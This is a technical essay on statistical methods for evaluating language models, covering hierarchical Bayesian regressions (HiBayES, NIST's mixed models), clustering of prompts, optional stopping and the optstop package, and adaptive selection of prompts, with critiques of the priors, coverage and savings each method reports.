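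Even with these checks, the analyst has to choose the model. According to the documentation for *HiBayES*, a package from the UK AI Security Institute, users should explore and understand their data and propose candidate models before using it. The package reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, and makes the chosen analysis easy to repeat.

### Coding and reasoning: the same intervals by another route

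In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior mean was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

The conventional 95% intervals are 44.2% to 49.8% and 83.1% to 84.9%, practically the same as the Bayesian ones. With this much data, neither the prior nor the hierarchy has much effect on the domain estimates. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the conventional error bars are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and would lead to overconfidence, but those bars extend one standard error on each side, while a 95% interval extends about two.

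Their objection to the overall average is stronger. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives an accuracy of about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because there are five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the domains. Averaging the two domain scores does the same without a prior and gives about 65.5%, with a 95% interval of ±1.4 points for these two domains. Two domains provide very little information about how performance would vary across others.

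The first example also leaves out an important level, the benchmark. Its coding questions come from two benchmarks, 1,000 from DS-1000 (data-science programming) and 257 from MBPP (short Python programs). In the paper's second example, the interval for Claude on DS-1000 is 34% to 40%. Together with the coding average of 47%, this implies well over 80% on MBPP. The 47% average therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, the same problem Luettgau and colleagues criticise in the overall average.

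The second example includes the subdomains and compares Claude with GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, with an interval of 47% to 53%. It also did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where its interval was 80% to 83% and Claude's was 75% to 78%. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. The posterior also shows that the gap is larger on DS-1000, which Luettgau and colleagues count as an advantage, but conventional confidence intervals would show that too. Neither analysis uses the fact that both models answered the same questions.

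### What the priors do with twenty questions

The prior on $\sigma_d$ puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits. If $\sigma_d$ were 0.2, two domains with accuracies near 50% would typically differ by about seven percentage points. Claude's two domains differ by 1.8 logits, or 37 points. Thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior in that example, but HiBayES is meant for much smaller evaluations.

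Suppose a language model answers 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 40 points. By a rough calculation, the printed priors would put both accuracies near 64%, about two points apart. These priors favor small differences between domains, and twenty questions per domain are too few to outweigh them, so the regression treats almost the whole gap as chance. With a HalfNormal(1) prior on the spread, well over half of the gap would remain.

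Luettgau and colleagues' prior on the spread is strongly informative. In a prior predictive check, almost every simulated evaluation would have similar scores in both domains. Luettgau and colleagues nevertheless call their priors "mildly informative", and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) call them non-informative in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*.

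HiBayES's equivalence rule also works badly with small samples. Under this rule, two language models count as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies inside the other's. If one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and another gets three of five, their 95% credible intervals under a uniform prior are about 57% to 63% and 22% to 88%. The models would count as equivalent, although five answers give almost no information about the second one. A ROPE avoids this error because it requires a precise estimate of the difference itself.

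### Reasoning effort on agent tasks

The third example is closer to the problem HiBayES was designed for. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran o1 and o3-mini at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high, but ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without reasoning. This gave 11,650 results, with between 789 (GPT-4.5-preview) and 4,664 (o3-mini) per model.

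Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A binomial distribution with one success probability rarely produces such results. If $p = 0.5$, ten attempts all succeed or all fail only 0.2% of the time. The researchers therefore gave each combination of model, task and effort its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution like the one Bowyer and colleagues use for reading passages. The regression determines the distribution's mean, $p$, and a small value of its other parameter, $\varphi$, pushes the rates towards 0 and 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 1$, ten attempts all succeed or all fail 35% of the time. The regression sums a model effect, a difficulty effect, a task effect and a slope for reasoning effort, which can differ for each model and difficulty level.

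To compare this beta-binomial regression with alternatives, Luettgau and colleagues use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data. Apart from a conventional factor of −2, it is

$$\sum_i \log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid \theta_s)\right) - \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_s\big[\log p(y_i \mid \theta_s)\big].$$

The first term measures how well the $S$ posterior draws predict each observed result $y_i$. The second penalizes flexibility and is large when the predictions vary widely from draw to draw.

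The beta-binomial regression had a better WAIC than both a binomial regression with the same effects and one without reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues take the second result as evidence that effort matters, but the models in that comparison also differ in the beta layer, which alone could explain the result. Comparing beta-binomial models with and without the reasoning term would isolate the effect of effort.

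The estimated slopes are better evidence. Their 95% intervals were above zero at every level of difficulty for o3-mini, but only on easy and medium tasks for o1. The slopes for Claude and GPT-4.5-preview were indistinguishable from zero, but each model ran at only one level of effort, so these estimates reflect a prior centred on zero.

### Four methods with less data

A follow-up study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the approach against simpler ones. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on two question-answering examples and one agent benchmark:

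- "naive" confidence intervals, which treat all results as independent
- a bootstrap that resamples single items
- a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups
- the hierarchical Bayesian regressions in HiBayES.

The study also varied the amount of data on the agent benchmark. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates of performance, which could make models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical regressions were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark. There, their estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

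Stable estimates are useful when each result is expensive, because an evaluator wants a small pilot and a full study to produce similar estimates, but they can still be inaccurate. If an analyst divided every cluster-bootstrap estimate by four, the estimates would vary only a quarter as much but would badly understate the effect. A prior centred on zero also shrinks estimates when data are scarce, though it shrinks them less as data accumulate. Researchers need simulations with a known true effect to distinguish useful pooling from excessive shrinkage.

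*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) provides such simulations for a frequentist method, using success rates based on real tests of agents that operate computer applications. When a bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling at every level of the hierarchy raised this to 95%. Accounting for the hierarchy can therefore correct the width of an interval without a prior or posterior.

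### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues also use hierarchical regressions, which they call generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared the GLMMs with "regression-free" methods, which average the question scores directly.

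On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM and the regression-free method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMM intervals were narrower. For benchmark accuracy, the regression-free method gave much narrower intervals than the usual formula, which wrongly adds uncertainty about the choice of questions.

The GLMM gets its extra precision by making additional assumptions about the data. NIST says that the estimates agree when the models are "well specified", and that GLMMs offer some means of checking their assumptions. A GLMM usually assumes that question effects follow a normal distribution on the logit scale, which may fit agent benchmarks poorly when an agent solves most tasks either always or never.

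The hierarchical models also provide information that an average score does not. Some of the language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. By the variance formula above, an evaluator would gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated answers on the fallacy task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of questions for the language models was only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned.

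NIST appears to have used a frequentist fitting method. Its announcement does not name the method, but it refers to confidence intervals and "random effect" values and mentions neither priors nor posteriors. In a typical frequentist fit, the software averages the likelihood over the unknown question effects, finds the best-fitting values of the remaining parameters, and then uses those values to estimate each question's effect. This last step shrinks the estimates, so partial pooling does not require a Bayesian analysis.

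If NIST's models are frequentist, their narrower intervals come from the hierarchy and its assumptions. Fitting the same models with Bayesian methods would add direct probabilities for statements such as "model A is better than model B by at least two points". It would also account for uncertainty about the spreads in every other estimate, which matters most when a level contains few groups.

### Few groups, and tasks with perfect scores

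A simple frequentist estimate of the true variance between groups subtracts the error variance of each group's average from the observed variance of the averages, and replaces a negative result with zero. When the estimate is zero, the regression treats the groups as identical even if they differ. If the true variance equals the error variance and errors are normally distributed, the estimate is zero 52% of the time with two groups, 32% with four and 12% with ten.

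A Bayesian regression averages over many possible values of the spread between groups instead of using just one. But with only two groups, the prior largely determines which values are plausible, as in the example with 20 questions per domain. An analyst with only two or three domains can avoid this dependence on the prior by estimating each domain separately and making no claim about domains in general.

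Perfect and zero scores on single tasks can make results look more certain than they are. In the example with 20 tasks, 18 had no failures or no successes, so they added nothing to the estimated noise. But a task with a true success rate of 75% would pass all ten attempts about 6% of the time, so the interval of ±2.2 points for these tasks is too narrow. With three attempts per task, a common number for computer-use agents, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that the usual 95% interval contained a task's true success rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, even with one attempt.

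Resampling whole groups does not fix this, because a bootstrap cannot produce a failure that is absent from the data. For data in which each person wrote several texts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented person before resampling. This pseudo-count works much like a weak prior. In a logistic regression, the best-fitting effect for a task with a perfect score is infinite if it is estimated separately, but a hierarchical model keeps it finite through the shared distribution of task effects.

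### Grouping prompts by meaning

All these methods need to know which results belong together. Benchmarks often contain reworded versions of the same prompt without labelling them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts automatically by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Their method works as follows:

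1. Draw a number of clusters $S$ from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Divide the prompts into $S$ clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Give all prompts in cluster $k$ the same success probability $p_k$, with a uniform prior, and draw it from its beta posterior.
4. Average the $p_k$, giving each cluster equal weight.
5. Weight the draw by how well that clustering explains the results, and repeat 10,000 times.

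This is again importance sampling, with no Markov chain.

The researchers tested two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, with four sets of attacks from the security scanner Garak, sending each prompt 25 times. Clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with the baselines. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

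The largest change came on 58 prompts designed to make a model produce control codes for a computer terminal. The table shows the estimated success rate of these attacks, with 95% intervals for the plain average and credible intervals for the other two methods.

| Method | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.28) |
| Clusters from embeddings | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) | 0.24 (0.24 to 0.24) |
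| Groups labelled by people | 0.20 (0.20 to 0.20) | 0.23 (0.23 to 0.24) |

Mamba looks clearly more vulnerable by the plain average. The gap nearly disappears with embedding clusters and reverses with human labels. The human grouping predicted held-out results slightly worse than the embedding clusters, which Llewellyn and colleagues attribute to its using rigid groups where the boundaries are unclear. On the other three sets of attacks, clustering moved the estimates by at most three points.

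Clustering narrowed the intervals here, even though it reduced the number of independent prompts. This can happen because the model estimates the average over the clusters in the benchmark, each tested many times. It gives every cluster an independent uniform prior and does not estimate a population that new clusters would come from. In NIST's terms, the result is closer to a reweighted benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy. An interval for new kinds of attack would have to be wider.

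The reweighting also changes what the average means. If eight of ten prompts are versions of one attack that always works, and the other two are different attacks that never work, the plain average is 80% and the cluster average is 33%. The cluster average is more useful for learning what share of attack types succeed, but if real attackers mostly use the first type, the plain average is closer to the risk. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make this choice explicit by weighting each domain and subdomain by how often they expect users to need it. They also use a set of priors instead of one and report the resulting range of posteriors to show how much the answer depends on the prior.

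## Stopping an evaluation when the posterior is narrow enough

The analyses described so far mostly take the amount of data as given. When each result is expensive, an evaluator would rather check results as they arrive and stop once there are enough. Whether this distorts the conclusions depends on the method of analysis and the reason for stopping.

### Why looking early breaks a p-value

A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, and repeating it as data accumulate raises that chance. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and tests for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests rejects fairness in 16.5% of the simulations. In the simulated surveys of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), testing after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, raises the false-alarm rate to about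 35%.

A frequentist therefore has to include the stopping rule in the analysis. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls leaving it out "really no better than making up data". A Bayesian does not have to adjust the posterior, for the same reason that two sampling plans gave the same posterior in the example with six datasets. If an experimenter stops after $n$ results, the probability of those results and of stopping there is

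$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \theta)\; s(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

where $s$ is the probability that someone who sees these results continues up to the $n$th and then stops. It depends on the results and the plan but not on $\theta$, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

### The rate of false claims

The stopping rule affects the long-run rate of false claims even when the posterior is correct after every result. With a flat prior and normal data, the posterior probability that model A is worse equals a one-sided p-value. A Bayesian who stops as soon as either model has a 0.975 probability of being better therefore makes the same decisions as a frequentist who keeps checking for a two-sided $p < 0.05$, and makes just as many false claims when the models are equally good.

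Defenders of optional stopping reply that the posterior odds remain calibrated whatever the stopping rule. Rouder made this argument in 2014, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) discusses it. Among all experiments that stop at odds of 3 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is right three times as often as it is wrong. This holds only if true effects occur as often as the prior implies. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) simulated experiments with a fixed true effect instead, and found the stated odds somewhat wrong at a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping.

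A Bayes factor against an exact null hypothesis gives more protection. If the null is true, the Bayes factor in favour of the alternative has an expected value of 1 at every sample size, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated fair coins and checked the Bayes factor after each of up to 500 tosses. It reached 20 for 4.2% of the coins when the alternative was fixed in advance, and for 22.5% when the calculation used the best-fitting alternative.

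Frequentists use the same inequality to build "anytime-valid" tests. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1, no matter when the analyst stops. Rejecting the null when it reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ under every stopping rule. In the simulation with five looks, an e-process rejected the null for 3.1% of fair coins. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies e-processes to rankings of language models. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut the computation for a leaderboard by 80% with sequential tests and an allowed interval width of 2.5 points. The savings vary, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, warns that comparing two close models may require almost the full benchmark.

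### Stopping at a set precision

If an evaluator stops when one model is ahead, the lead is more likely to be due to luck. Stopping when the posterior interval is narrow enough mostly avoids this problem. If the noise is normal and its variance is known, the interval's width depends only on the number of results, so the evaluation stops at the same point whether the scores are high or low.

For right-or-wrong answers, the interval's width also depends on the score. If answers are independent, getting a 97% interval narrower than five percentage points takes about 1,880 answers at an accuracy of 50%, but only 680 at 90% and 360 at 95%. A run that begins with unusually extreme results will therefore stop too soon. The risk is greatest for scores near zero. With a uniform prior, 68 failures in a row are enough to stop the run, and a model with a true success rate of 2% has a 25% chance of producing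 them.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a Python package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that uses this kind of rule. Whereas HiBayES analyses finished evaluations, optstop fits similar models while the evaluation runs. The user divides the evaluation into groups, usually one for each combination of model and task. For right-or-wrong answers, the model of a group is

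$$s_i \sim Binomial(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \text{logit}(\theta_i) = \mu + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0,1),$$

with $\mu \sim N(0, 1.5)$ and an exponential prior with mean 1 on $\sigma$. Here $s_i$ is the number of correct answers in $n_i$ attempts at question $i$. The package then works as follows:

1. After each answer, update a beta distribution for that question, and stop repeating the question if its interval is narrower than a set limit.
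2. At regular intervals, refit the group's model by MCMC and compute the average of the $\theta_i$.
3. Stop the whole group if the 97% credible interval for this average is narrower than a limit $\delta$, such as 0.05.
4. Otherwise, fit a line to the recent interval widths and stop if its slope is almost zero.
5. If neither rule applies, continue to the planned number of answers.

The fourth step is a fallback for groups that would need too many answers to reach $\delta$. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains this rule by saying that "the data has nothing more to tell us", which is an overstatement. Interval widths shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the narrowing always slows, but four times as many answers would still halve the width.

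If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with $\delta$ and makes the fallback five times stricter. This gives rare successes more time to appear, which matters when a single success would reveal a dangerous capability.

The method assumes that the questions come in random order and that the answers within a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the easy questions came first, the evaluation of a group could stop before reaching the hard ones. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, can shuffle questions but does not by default.

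### Nine settings, 2,000 answers each

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. Three settings scored answers as right or wrong, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o on science and general-knowledge questions. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with limits on answer length to produce low, medium and high scores. Every evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped.

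| Type of score | Level | Answers before stopping | Saved | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Low | 318 | 84% | Undecided |
| Right or wrong | Middle | 815 | 59% | Undecided |
| Right or wrong | High | about 460 | 77% | Equivalent |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Low | about 490 | 75% | Equivalent |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Middle | 857 | 57% | Equivalent |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | High | 152 | 92% | Undecided |
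| Continuous | Low | 54 | 97% | Equivalent |
| Continuous | Middle | 142 | 93% | Equivalent |
| Continuous | High | 100 | 95% | Equivalent |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores from the shortened and full evaluations differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings depend heavily on how many answers were planned, because the stopping point depends only on the answers so far. In another of Pilditch's tests, optstop stopped at answer 247 whether the plan was for 250 answers or 500, so it saved 1% of the answers in the first case and 51% in the second. With one answer per question instead of ten, optstop would have saved nothing in five of the nine settings.

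The last column of the table comes from an equivalence test. For each question, Pilditch compared the average score up to the stopping point with the average over all ten answers. The ROPE was ±0.02, or ±0.1 on the ten-point rating scale. Pilditch then pooled the nine settings in a hierarchical model and estimated an average change of 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. After pooling, all nine settings counted as equivalent.

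This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paired test covers only questions that the shortened run reached, so it cannot detect errors from skipping the others. In the continuous setting with high scores, the paired difference was 0.003, but the overall scores differed by 0.022, which is outside the ROPE. The pooled estimate is also weak evidence about right-or-wrong scores, because those three settings have the noisiest differences and, by a rough calculation, carry only about 5% of the weight. For ratings, Pilditch describes the pooled ROPE as narrower than the original, but it is twice as wide, since ±0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale is ±0.2 on the ten-point scale. The undecided rating setting would have passed at that width without pooling.

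Pilditch also reports simulations in which 94% intervals contained the true population accuracy only about 80% of the time, and attributes this to limited data and an indirect target. The formula suggests a more specific cause, which is that the average of the $\theta_i$ covers only the questions already tried, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty about other questions. In these simulations, the choice of questions and the noise in the answers contributed equally to the variance, so an interval that reflects only the noise is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and has 82% coverage. In NIST's terms, optstop stops when its estimate of benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions tried, is precise enough. This may be well before its estimate of generalized accuracy is equally precise.

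Order mattered little for right-or-wrong and continuous scores. Pilditch replayed each of these six settings in 15 random orders, and all 90 shortened intervals contained the full-run score. For ratings, optstop estimates the most common rating instead of the mean, so its interval often misses the mean, as it did in all 15 replays of the low setting.

### Separate tests of the caution rule and the fallback

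None of the nine settings triggered the caution rule, because even the weakest model solved about 5% of its problems. Pilditch tested the rule on artificial data with a realised success rate of 0.65%. Without the rule, optstop stopped after 120 answers and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With the rule set to its usual factor of five, optstop stopped after 910 answers and estimated 0.8%. With larger factors, it used most of the 2,000 answers and gained little accuracy.

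However, this test applied the rule to success rates below 10%, whereas the package's default is 1%. The run that stopped too early had an estimate of 2.7%, so the default would not have prevented the error if optstop compares that estimate with the threshold. An evaluator looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

The fallback never triggered in the nine settings either. To test it, Pilditch made its slope threshold 100 times looser, and it then saved 75% to 81% of the answers at every accuracy and every $\delta$. How it behaves with the default settings is unknown.

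### What refitting costs

An adaptive evaluation fits its model many times, often to very few data, so the sampler has to run reliably without someone checking each fit. For this reason, Pilditch chose the logit-normal model over the Beta-Binomial, which draws each question's success rate from a beta distribution. The two models gave nearly the same estimates and interval widths in 675 simulated datasets, even though the data came from a Beta-Binomial process. But the Beta-Binomial produced 120 times as many divergent transitions as the logit-normal at middling accuracies. At accuracies of exactly 0% or 100%, it produced 73,646 divergent transitions, compared with 8 for the logit-normal, and its effective sample size fell as low as 7.

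This comparison shows that the logit-normal model is easier to sample with MCMC, not that the Beta-Binomial must take a lot of computation. As in the model for reading passages, integrating out the success rates leaves only two unknowns, so a program could evaluate their posterior on a grid without MCMC.

For continuous scores, optstop models each question's average instead of every answer. The theoretical speed-up equals the number of answers per question. With 50 questions and 20 answers to each, the likelihood has 50 terms instead of 1,000, a 20-fold reduction. In the three continuous settings, optstop stopped before any question had a second answer, so averaging would not have made it faster.

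Pilditch gives no measured running times but reports a serious sampling failure in a check of whether the shortened runs preserved the ranking of the three rating settings. In the fit to the full data, 7,982 of 8,000 draws were divergent and the lowest effective sample size was 23. Pilditch calls the estimates unreliable and relies instead on a model of the continuous scores, which had no divergences and gave the same ranking. In a live evaluation, nobody will inspect dozens of refits by hand, so a bad fit could go unnoticed and end the run.

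### Choosing the next prompt

Optstop decides when to stop. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, decide which prompt to send next, and their method needs no Markov chain. Each prompt $m$ has its own success probability $\theta_m$ with a beta posterior. The quantity of interest is the number of prompts for which $\theta_m$ exceeds a threshold $\nu$. If $\gamma_m$ is the posterior probability that $\theta_m$ is at or below $\nu$, the variance of this number is

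$$\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m).$$

The greedy version of the method sends the prompt whose next answer should reduce this sum the most. With a threshold of 0.75 and uniform priors, a prompt with three successes in four attempts contributes 0.232 to the variance, and one more answer should reduce this by about 0.020. A prompt with no successes in four attempts contributes only 0.001, so another answer should reduce the variance very little.

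Longjohn and colleagues compared this greedy method with sending every prompt equally often. They replayed stored answers 200 times for JailbreakBench and 1,000 times for each of the other benchmarks. They recorded how many answers the greedy method needed to match the accuracy that equal allocation reached with its full budget.

| Benchmark | Behaviour measured | Threshold | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
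| MT-Bench, 80 open-ended prompts | A judge prefers GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 nano | 0.75 | 48% |
| JailbreakBench, 100 harmful requests | GPT-4o mini refuses | 0.95 | 0% |
| ALFWorld, 15 simulated household tasks | GPT-5.4 mini succeeds | 0.90 | 47% |
| GAIA, 27 assistant questions | GPT-5.4 nano answers correctly | 0.90 | 40% |

The method saved nothing on JailbreakBench because the model refused nearly every request almost every time, which left few uncertain prompts to concentrate on. But it saved 54% to 84% there with thresholds of 0.8 or lower.

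The savings on the two agent benchmarks also depend on the definition of accuracy. When Longjohn and colleagues measured error against the posterior after all the stored answers, equal allocation had about three times the greedy method's error after ten answers per prompt. Against a simple count of prompts whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, equal allocation's error was only 2% larger than the greedy method's on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. They point out that this count is noisy because it uses only 20 answers per prompt.

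Adaptive sampling can amplify the errors of a model that fits the data badly. In a test with simulated ratings from two judges, 90% intervals from a flexible Dirichlet model contained the true value in at least 98% of runs. A model that assumed one peak per prompt fitted the two-peaked ratings badly, and its intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs, because adaptive sampling kept selecting the prompts that the model fitted worst.

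Separate adaptive runs are a problem when comparing two systems because each system would get a different mix of prompts. Longjohn and colleagues therefore propose choosing each prompt for both systems together. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 answers per system, this joint rule picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 74% for equal allocation. Separate adaptive runs reached 92%, but the two systems rarely received the same prompts equally often.

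### When fitting is cheaper than asking

With beta posteriors, updating after an answer means adding one to a parameter, which takes negligible computation compared with a model call. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a richer method, choosing questions with a Bayesian model of earlier language models' results. It reports intervals of similar width with up to five times fewer queries and little or no extra computation.

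No measured times are available for optstop, so its cost can only be estimated roughly. Suppose it refits after every ten answers, each refit takes 30 seconds on four processor cores, and an hour on one core costs five cents. The middle right-or-wrong setting would then need about 80 refits, costing 13 cents, to avoid 1,165 model calls. Using optstop would save money if a call costs more than about a hundredth of a cent. At ten dollars per agent task, it would save more than 11,000 dollars.

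Time can matter more than money. Eighty refits of 30 seconds take 40 minutes. If the evaluator could run all 1,980 calls in parallel in ten minutes, waiting for each refit would make the evaluation slower. Refitting after every 100 answers would cut the wait to about five minutes, but the evaluator might collect up to 99 unnecessary answers.
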